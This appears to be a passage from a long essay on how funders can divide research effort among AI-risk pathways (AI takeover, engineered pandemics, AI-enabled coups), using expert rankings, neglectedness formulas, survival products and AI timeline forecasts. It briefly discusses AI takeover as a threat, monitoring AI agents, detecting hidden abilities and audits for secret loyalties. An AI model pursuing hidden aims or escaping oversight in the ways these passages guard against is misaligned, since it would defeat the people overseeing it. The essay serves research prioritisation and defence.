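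A funder can estimate *R* more accurately for a single pathway by identifying who works on each step in its fault tree, whatever they call their field. This would include vaccine developers and companies that screen DNA orders for biological misuse, and constitutional lawyers for coups. The estimate will be rough, but an error of 50% matters little when fields differ in size by a factor of ten or more.

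### Two expert rankings

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate areas of research directly. For *Expert Survey*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 took part. The experts chose fields they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

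| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 44 | Access control for AI models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
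| 60 | Tracing features and circuits in neural networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The order of the top-ranked areas could easily change because so few experts rated each one. If one of the three experts who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 3, forecasting would have fallen from first place to sixth. The high scores for monitoring agents and detecting hidden abilities are more reliable because more experts rated those areas and largely agreed.

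The ratings also leave out most of what a funder needs for the three-factor formula. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how much work was already under way, although an expert might have considered this when judging what another $10 million would achieve. The scores can range only from 1 to 25, but marginal value can vary far more than that between fields.

The survey's coverage is the main problem with using it to divide effort among pathways. O'Brien and colleagues restricted it to technical work on or around AI models, so it left out policy and most research on gradual disempowerment. They also dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, including methods to prevent AI from concentrating power. A funder who treated the ranking as complete might conclude that nobody considers such research valuable, when it is missing because hardly anyone rated it.

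The survey is more useful for comparing areas within a field than for comparing fields. Of the 76 areas that remained, validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while tracing features and circuits, also part of interpretability, ranked 60th. A funder who knew only that interpretability has 657 conference papers might dismiss both as overcrowded.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, made neglectedness part of the calculation. Fourteen workshop participants rated the importance of possible security projects, seven other experts estimated the effort each would require, and the research team counted the existing efforts. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as

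importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The last part of the formula divides the credit equally among the existing efforts and the new one. When many efforts already exist, this is close to the 1/*R* of the logarithmic model. When none exist, the added 1 prevents the formula from dividing by zero and giving the first project an infinite value.

This calculation changes the order. A public collection of security guidance scores 8.75 for importance and 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, the highest cost-effectiveness score of all. Confidential computing, which protects an AI model while it is running, scores 42.73 for importance but only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, because it is hard to do and others are already working on it. By the published scores, only developing security audits for AI companies ranks in the top ten on both measures.

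A funder shouldn't rely on the exact order of the ranking. Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 participants rate a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises the project's average by 6.4 points, and changing two raises it by more than the gap between first and tenth place. The formula also counts every existing effort equally, so Resolution, a new organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving for alignment research, would count the same as a much smaller project.

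Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security audits and attack tests for AI systems. Standards for these services ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers at the research organisation RAND checked the paper with it in mind. This review is a reasonable safeguard, but Irregular's staff also helped to design the workshop. A funder could repeat the effort ratings with experts who have no commercial interest in the results.

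### Thresholds and new fields

The 1/*R* rule is a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem's difficulty, and they should depart from it when they know more. A commenter on the essay about tractability gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one at the start of the pandemic, so the rule would have made the first few million dollars look extraordinarily valuable. But increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have ended the pandemic, because neither amount could pay to vaccinate billions of people. By contrast, an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

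Research on AI risk can have similar thresholds. Suppose audits for secret loyalties are useless until every leading company allows them, and getting their agreement takes 300 researcher-years. In the three-pathway example, coup research has 50, so another 100 would achieve nothing by themselves. The funder should then fund takeover research instead, unless others are likely to provide the remaining 150 or the early work would persuade them to do so.

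The IAPS survey contains some evidence of thresholds. The experts considered access control for AI models one of the most important areas but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work probably needs larger programmes over more years. But a low tractability rating could also mean that the work is hard at any scale. Before committing $100 million, a funder should ask the experts what they expect that sum to achieve.

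Returns in new fields may also diminish more slowly than a logarithmic law implies. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If coup research followed a square-root law from its present 50 researcher-years, it would remain the best choice until it had 5,000, rather than 500 under a logarithmic law. The field would probably mature long before then, and a count of leading contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

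In a very small field, each new researcher may add more than the last. If only two people study AI-enabled coups, nobody else can check their work and students can't find a supervisor. A tenth researcher might make the other nine more productive. In that case, a single small grant is a worse option than either building the field up quickly or leaving it alone.

Sometimes a field has nobody to fund. Another commenter on the tractability essay studied ways to help people adapt to extreme heat and gave up on it as an area for donations because no organisations existed to receive them. Money can sometimes remove this obstacle. Coefficient Giving now treats creating missing organisations as part of its job, and its Project Tailwind looks for people to found ambitious AI safety projects. But founding an organisation takes time, so funders should compare an empty field's potential with the work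 they could support before the danger arrives.

### Problems that research may not solve

A problem may be neglected because nobody can solve it. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, tractability is proportional to *p*, the chance of eventual success, so a near-zero *p* makes additional work nearly worthless even if few people are doing it. In the three-pathway example, if research on takeover were certain to succeed eventually and research on coups had only a 10% chance, additional research on each would be equally valuable.

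Failure is also evidence about *p*. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem has no solution, and that otherwise solving it would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. After 100 researcher-years without success, the chance that it has no solution rises to 57%. After 10,000, it is 80%. A long record of failure therefore counts against a large field by more than its size alone would suggest. In a small field, a short record of failure is only weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

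Even a soluble problem can be intractable for now if nobody knows how to start working on it. The essay on tractability compares such problems with teleportation. Nothing in current physics indicates how to achieve it, so a researcher who wanted to work on it would have to study something else and hope for a new theory. Research on gradual disempowerment does have an obvious next step, measuring human influence, although nobody yet knows how to do it well. A funder can ask researchers in any small field what they would do in their first year. If they can't answer, a small grant to find a plan makes more sense than a large one for the research itself, and looking for a plan may also reveal something about the pathway's probability.

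Research can also do harm. One expert in the IAPS survey worried that forecasting new AI abilities, the highest-scoring area, would also help developers create them. A commenter on the tractability essay wrote that Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, has said that almost all the AI governance proposals he examines are as likely to do harm as good. If he is right, the usual tractability estimates are too high for such work, because they include only the progress it might make.

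### The danger of a single guess at difficulty

Some arguments for working on a problem start from a single estimate of how hard it is. Suppose the world will put 1,000 researcher-years into preventing a takeover before the danger arrives, and an advocate estimates that success takes 1,100. Another 100 researcher-years would then seem to remove the entire 10% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose instead that the difficulty could be anywhere from 110 to 11,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely. The advocate's estimate is still in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. But the chance that the difficulty falls between 1,000 and 1,100 is only 2%, so the extra work lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 10. If the range is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, from 11 to 110,000, the benefit halves, to about 0.1 percentage points.

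A single estimate can also make useful work look pointless. If the advocate had estimated that 2,000 researcher-years were needed, another 100 would seem to achieve nothing, because the total would reach only 1,100. With a range of 110 to 11,000, the same work has a 2% chance of deciding the outcome. Most research on a large problem will not decide the outcome, but it can still be worth funding because the outcome matters so much.

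Like ranges for probability and severity, ranges for the three factors can produce a wrong estimate if the factors depend on each other. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI makes coups easy and solving 1% of the problem would save 100,000 lives, but research can't solve any of it. In the second, institutions are stronger, solving 1% of the problem would save 10,000 lives, and a 1% increase in effort solves 0.1% of it. The average importance is 55,000 lives and the average tractability is 0.05, so multiplying them gives 2,750 lives saved for a 1% increase in effort. The true average is 500, because the work saves nobody in the first future and 1,000 people in the second. When a pathway is most dangerous in the futures where research can't help, the funder should multiply the factors within each future before averaging.

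## How progress on one pathway changes the value of work on another

The value of work on one pathway can depend on how well the others are handled. Stopping an AI takeover achieves less if an engineered pandemic kills everyone a year later, and a tool built to detect hostile AI may also help detect terrorists. Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness for each pathway separately leaves out these links, so the programmes that score best individually may not make the best combination.

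### Surviving every pathway

Suppose that the pathways are independent and that a catastrophe on any of them would permanently end humanity's prospects. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the risks, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

Reducing one risk helps only if humanity survives the others. With independent risks of 40% and 20%, the chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Cutting the second risk by ten points raises it to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, a gain of 6 points. If other researchers have already reduced the first risk to 10%, the same cut raises survival from 72% to 81%, a gain of 9 points, which makes work on the second pathway 50% more valuable than before.

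Multiplying the survival chances also favours work on the larger risk. Starting from risks of 40% and 20%, a ten-point cut in the first adds 8 points to overall survival, while the same cut in the second adds 6. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings overall survival to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

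Research often removes a share of a risk instead of a fixed number of percentage points. Its value is then proportional to the *odds* of catastrophe, *p* / (1 − *p*). The odds are 0.67 for a 40% risk and 0.25 for a 20% risk. Removing a tenth of the 40% risk is therefore worth 2.7 times as much as removing a tenth of the 20% risk, although the risk is only twice as large.

People don't find this intuitive. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks, given the chance of surviving each and how much the money would improve it. Participants gave more to risks where money would help more, but too little to those with low chances of survival, and on average they spread the budget too evenly. One group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, but its choices were no better. Elga and colleagues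 suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, along with how each would change the total risk. The participants were members of the public, so experienced funders might do better.

### Why the correction is usually small

Most of the survival chances in that experiment were far lower than the ones funders usually work with. In an online discussion of the study, Elga compared risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%. A small improvement in the first raises the overall chance of survival by only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, the difference is about 24%. He agreed with a commenter that the effect matters very little when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord says the same in an appendix to his book *The Precipice*.

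Ord's estimates show that one risk can have little effect on the value of reducing another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that Ord puts the chance of unaligned AI causing an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%, and the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000. The AI risk lowers the value of defending against asteroids by a tenth, which is small compared with the thousandfold difference between the two risks.

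When a funder compares two pathways, the risk on any third pathway reduces the value of work on both by the same proportion, so it can't change their ranking. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of takeover, 3% of a biological attack and 5% of a coup, 100 more researcher-years lowered the chance of takeover by 0.14 percentage points and of a coup by 0.79. After accounting for the other two risks in each case, the gains in survival are 0.13 and 0.69 points. An error in the estimate of tractability could easily matter more than this correction.

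The correction is larger for people who think a catastrophe is likely, but it should be based on the risk that will remain after the work others are expected to do. McAleese guessed in 2022 that superintelligent AI would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it were built that year. Using that figure for takeover would halve the value of work on every other pathway, but it leaves out any safety work done after 2022. Ord's 10% already allows for a serious effort to reduce the danger, so a funder who expects such an effort should discount work on the other pathways by a tenth, even if an AI built today would be much more dangerous.

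### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The survival product applies to catastrophes that can happen only once. By contrast, if an attack kills a million people, the losses from a second attack add to those from the first.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that make society poorer without ending it. It measures the benefit of preventing one as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to do so. The simplest example has two periods, now and later. Two disasters are certain to strike in the second period, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Welfare is minus the sum of 1 / consumption in the two periods, so the same loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

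| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

When each disaster is considered alone, preventing it is worth 40% of consumption, more than it costs. Yet society does best by preventing only one, because paying for the first leaves people poorer, and preventing the second is then worth only 33% of what they have left.

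Martin and Pindyck generalise this into a rule that benefits add but costs multiply. If *B* is the benefit of preventing a disaster and *K* the cost, both measured as proportional changes in welfare, society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) / product of the (1 + *K*)s.

Doing nothing scores 1. A government might have a choice of one large project with *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and two small ones, each with *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. The large project scores 1.33 alone and a small one scores 1.28, so a government that could afford only one should choose the large one. All three together score 1.37, but the two small projects without the large one score 1.41, the highest of any combination. A government that started with the large project and added to it would never find that combination. It has to compare every possible set, of which there are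 128 for seven disasters.

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, using figures they call rough. Under the rule, a moderately risk-averse society should prevent five of them and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. A highly risk-averse society should prevent four, including a climate catastrophe, and accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

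### What carries over to research effort

The multiplying costs mostly don't matter for work on AI risk. They matter when projects take a noticeable share of the world's income, and the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 is about 0.001% of world output. A long international halt to AI development might be expensive enough for them to matter.

Skilled people are much scarcer than money. About 600 people worked in technical AI safety in 2025, so a programme that hired 100 of them would probably make the next programme harder to staff. Funders who plan several large programmes should check that they aren't counting on the same people for all of them.

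Martin and Pindyck's work also shows that the direction of the correction depends on the kind of catastrophe. In the survival product, a second danger makes preventing the first less valuable, but in their two-disaster example it makes prevention more valuable. Preventing one disaster is worth 40% of consumption if the other is coming and 33% if it isn't, because whatever can be saved matters more to people who are about to be poor. This holds if people are sufficiently risk-averse. The result seems to extend to disasters that kill some of the population, since *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) finds that the risk of pandemics makes reducing economic risks significantly more valuable.

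A funder concerned with extinction or a permanent loss of human control should therefore use the survival product. It also suits Ord's purpose, because his concern is the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. For an attack that kills a million people, it makes more sense to add up the losses and give extra weight to those that would hit an already weakened society.

### Spillovers

A *spillover* is a benefit that one programme brings to another pathway. Martin and Pindyck account for spillovers by counting a policy's effect on every disaster it makes less likely, so a measure against nuclear terrorism also gets credit for any bioterrorism it prevents. Research can be valued the same way. If a method for monitoring AI systems lowers the chance of takeover by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of a biological attack by 1 percentage point, its value is roughly 1.5 points, whichever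 programme funded it.

Funders more often forget that a spillover can make the programme that receives it less valuable. Suppose a biological attack has a 4% chance of happening, and a programme on misuse could halve that, a reduction of 2 percentage points. If monitoring tools from takeover research have already lowered the chance to 2%, the misuse programme can reduce it by only 1 point. Counting the full benefit of both programmes would give a reduction of 4 points, which would eliminate the risk, but a 1% chance would remain.

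Spillovers from one programme can also make another more valuable. If researchers who study AI takeover persuade AI companies to admit outside auditors, people who study secret loyalties can use the same access to look for signs of a coup. Without that access, their audits might have been worthless.

Progress on alignment could have the largest spillover. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate most other existential risks, for example by inventing defences against asteroids. If so, work on those risks matters mainly before such a system exists, or if nobody ever builds one. This argument is much weaker for the other AI pathways, because a superintelligence aligned with one ruler could make a coup permanent.

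### Conflicts

Progress on one pathway can also make another more dangerous. Someone who wants to seize power with today's AI has to worry that the system will make mistakes, refuse or pursue some aim of its own. Research that makes AI reliably obey its operator reduces the risk of takeover by AI, but it also removes that worry and so makes AI a better tool for a human takeover.

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10% and the chance of a coup is 5%, and a research programme lowers the chance of a takeover to 8% but raises the chance of a coup to 6%. The chance of avoiding both rises from 85.5% to 86.5%, a gain of 1 point. An estimate that ignored the effect on coups would put the gain at 1.9 points. The programme is still worth funding, but it would do net harm if it raised the chance of a coup by more than about 2.1 points.

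Alignment research can make AI systems more useful to people plotting a coup, but changing what researchers align the systems with is a better response than stopping the research. A system that refuses to help its operator break the constitution is less useful to a plotter than one that obeys every order, and audits can check that nobody has secretly removed the refusal. Work on preventing coups also becomes more valuable as alignment research succeeds, so there is a good case for expanding the two together.

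Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, creates another conflict. It makes a coup harder for a small group that relies on exclusive access to powerful AI, because its opponents have the same model. It also gives the model to terrorists, who can remove its safeguards. If release lowers the chance of a coup from 5% to 3% and raises the chance of a biological attack from 3% to 4%, the chance of avoiding both rises by about 1 point. If it instead raises the chance of an attack to 6%, the chance of avoiding both falls by about 1 point. Nobody knows these figures well enough to say in general whether release lowers the combined risk, and the answer may differ between models. Wrongly releasing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can't recall published weights. Giving access to courts, universities and rival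 institutions would spread some of the power without giving the model to everyone.

Slowing down AI development involves a similar trade-off. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would give alignment researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percentage point. Natural dangers would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk a year, too little to justify hurrying. In his view, the serious danger of delay is longer exposure to other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, without an aligned superintelligence to help. That risk depends on how well society can protect itself in the meantime, which research on biological misuse tries to improve.

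### Correlation

A society that handles one danger well will probably handle others well too, because competent regulators, honest companies and calm relations between countries help on nearly every pathway. The essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises treating existential risks as almost independent, which lets people ask which one is biggest and then divide the work by danger. Toby Ord partly accounts for shared influences with what he calls risk factors. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he estimates that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to existential risk.

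Suppose society is equally likely to prove competent or careless. A competent society has a 5% risk of takeover and a 5% risk of a fatal pandemic, while a careless one has a 55% risk of each, so the average risk on each pathway is 30%. A research programme would halve the pandemic risk in either society. If we treated the pathways as independent, we would estimate that the programme raises the chance of survival by 15 × 0.7 = 10.5 percentage points. The true gain is 7.4 points, because most of the pandemic risk is in the careless society, where a takeover may well happen anyway.

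The result also depends on which society can use the research. A programme that works only where officials follow expert advice helps only the competent society and adds 1.2 points, while one that works only in the careless society adds 6.2. The difference favours defences that don't depend on a competent government, such as protective masks that people can buy and use themselves.

Another option is to make the competent society more likely. Raising its chance from 50% to 60% would add 7 points, nearly as much as halving the pandemic risk in both societies. As with a shared cause in a fault tree, the choice depends on which is easier to achieve.

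Correlation matters much less when the risks are small. With risks of 1% in the competent society and 9% in the careless one, halving the pandemic risk adds 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the risks are assumed to be independent. A funder still has to ask whether the research would work in the careless society, where the danger is greatest.

### Correcting a separate ranking

A funder can start with separate estimates and adjust them in five steps:

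1. Decide whether the catastrophes would be final. If so, use the survival product. If not, add up the losses.
2. For each programme, estimate the effect on every pathway, including harmful effects. Most of these will be close to zero.
3. Note which programmes duplicate each other's effects and which depend on each other.
4. If the risks or the usefulness of research would vary greatly between societies, repeat the estimates for each and average the results.
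5. Calculate the outcome for every combination the budget allows, and choose the best combination.

The last step compares complete budgets, as Elga and colleagues advise, which avoids the mistake of choosing the best programme first and then adding to it.

In this example with invented figures, a funder can afford two of three programmes that cost the same. The starting risks are 10% for takeover, 3% for a biological attack and 5% for a coup. Alignment research cuts takeover risk by 2 percentage points but raises coup risk by 1. Audits for secret loyalties cut coup risk by 1 point and takeover risk by 0.5, because they also detect some hostile aims. Monitoring cuts the risk of a biological attack by 1 point and takeover risk by 0.5, but it detects the same hostile aims as the audits. If the funder pays for both alignment research and audits, the audits also prevent the 1-point rise in coup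 risk that alignment research would cause.

| Programmes funded | Takeover | Biological attack | Coup | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1.0 points |
| Audits | 9.5% | 3% | 4% | 1.3 points |
| Monitoring | 9.5% | 2% | 5% | 1.3 points |
| Audits and monitoring | 9.5% | 2% | 4% | 2.2 points |
| Alignment and monitoring | 7.5% | 2% | 6% | 2.3 points |
| Alignment and audits | 7.5% | 3% | 4% | 3.2 points |

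Alignment does twice as much good on its own pathway as either of the other options does on its own. But it is the worst single choice once the funder also counts effects on other pathways. Alignment and the audits are still the best pair, because the audits remove alignment's main drawback.

The funder should then change the most doubtful estimates and see whether the best pair changes. If alignment research does not make coups more likely, alignment and monitoring also gain 3.2 points, and the two pairs are almost equally good. If the audits prevent only half of the extra coups, alignment and audits still gain 2.8 points and remain the best pair. So the funder can commit to alignment now and, before choosing the second agenda, fund further research on how much obedient AI would help someone planning a coup.

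## Dividing effort between early and late arrival of powerful AI

A funder who plans for powerful AI to arrive in 2040 may have nothing ready if it arrives in 2028, but planning only for 2028 means giving up every project that needs ten years to produce results.

### Build capacity first, if there is time

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) argued that people should begin by building capacity and leave most direct research on particular risks until later, because of *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from another kind, or that the industry would have fixed the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research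 done later.

Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early saves more wasted effort. Early training is useful for longer, and early recruits can bring in others, so Ord thought an hour spent on recruitment early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning that each stage depends on the one before, so extra people can't make up for a late start. He also saw a case for early research that shows whether a risk is real or helps a young field attract academics and donors.

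This advice assumes that the later researchers will have time to do their research. A scheme that takes six years to train a researcher adds no research if the danger arrives in four. Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. He recommended emphasising capacity over the following decade, which ended in 2024.

### Two models of early and late work

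Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in five years, while many others will have a chance to prepare for one that arrives in 40. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses two models to estimate how much this difference matters. Both compare safety research for human-level AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years of 2015) with research for AI that arrives "later" (in the following 50 years).

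His direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do. One more unit of work on a problem is then worth *p*, the chance that the problem arises, times the chance that the unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, the chance of solving it is proportional to *n* / *r*. Here *r* is all the work people will do before they need the solution, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is low if people are very nearsighted about the problem. The value of work on the early problem, divided by the value of work on the late one, is

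[*p*(soon) / *p*(later)] × [*n*(soon) / *n*(later)] × [*r*(later) / *r*(soon)].

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios, along with one that his growth model needs.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work before the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
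| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Using the medians, work on the early problem is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late problem, even though AI is much less likely to arrive early. The late problem will eventually receive ten times as much work, so one more unit adds less to it.

Cotton-Barratt points out that if the total amount of work, *r*, is uncertain, the value of extra work depends on the average of 1/*r*, not the average of *r*. Suppose a field will receive either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average is 5,050, but extra work is as valuable as it would be in a field certain to receive 198, because nearly all of its value comes from the case where the field receives only 100.

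The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that today's work draws in more people. Suppose *h* units of work have gone into a problem so far, and the total grows exponentially at a rate *g*. After *t* years it will be *h* × e^(*gt*). One extra unit today makes it (*h* + 1) × e^(*gt*), so the total stays higher by the same percentage for ever. With logarithmic returns, the benefit is

ln[(*h* + 1) / *h*] ≈ 1 / *h*,

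which doesn't depend on *t*. The deadline therefore drops out, and only the probabilities and the amounts of past work remain. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Assuming exponential growth for 50 years favours the late problem, but growth can't stay exponential that long if a field runs out of people to recruit. The estimates are also weak evidence, because they came from a handful of colleagues in 2015 and only the probabilities were estimated after a discussion. Combining all the lowest answers, and then all the highest, gives a range of 0.12 to 153 in the direct-value model and 0.17 to 17 in the growth model.

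The probabilities are the most obviously outdated part. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the ratios rise to 15 and 3, so both models favour the early problem. These figures still use the 2015 guesses about how much work each problem would receive, and the early problem has probably received more than people expected then. But with equal probabilities, the direct-value model would favour the late problem only if it received less than two thirds as much work as the early one, even though people will have decades longer to work on it.

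### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive, partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an *automated coder* as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than do without it. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a higher bar, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is a higher bar still, and is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

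A calculation from August 2026 shows how the group dates the lowest of these milestones, the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be a year later. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, the date would be about six months earlier.

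Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is less reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had changed his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

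Less than three months after the August forecast, the group sharply revised its timelines again. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this level of acceleration less than a 4% chance by November. Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

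This update deserves serious weight, but it depends heavily on a single estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter article on the update, Zvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

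Others expect a much longer wait. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
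|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world if misaligned | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything would probably meet Ord's threshold too, yet he gives his milestone only a 10% chance of arriving by early 2029. He wrote before METR's estimate and might now choose an earlier date. But in the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought transformative AI was likely to be a decade away.

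A funder can combine conflicting forecasts instead of choosing one. If one forecast gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 5%, weighting them equally gives 27.5%. Forecasts have also changed a lot in the past. According to Ord, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five years within a five-year period.

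Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake, even for someone who trusts one forecaster completely. In March, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan built only for the next term, the most likely one, would have ignored 65% of the probability.

### The value of success in different years

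The right division of effort depends on more than probability and neglectedness, because preventing a takeover may be worth more in some futures than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each scenario, the value of work to prevent takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one.

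MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good it would be by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on the conditions above it in the table. "Good enough values" are ones that would lead to a near-best future if people reflected on them well.

| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
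| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. If the two scenarios were equally likely, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the 2027 scenario were half as likely as the 2035 one, that threshold would be about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

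Both authors put the value lower again for 2045, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think extreme concentration of power is more likely there. The note gives Taylor's value for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Using 0.16 instead still leaves 2035 ahead.

MacAskill's and Taylor's totals for 2027 differ by a factor of nearly five, but their ratios are close. That is some reason to trust the ratios more than the totals, though not a strong one, since they say that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 first. The calculation also depends on contested judgements about whose values are good enough. A funder who only wants to prevent deaths in the next few decades can ignore the calculation and compare the lives saved in each scenario.

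Forethought gives different advice to different people:

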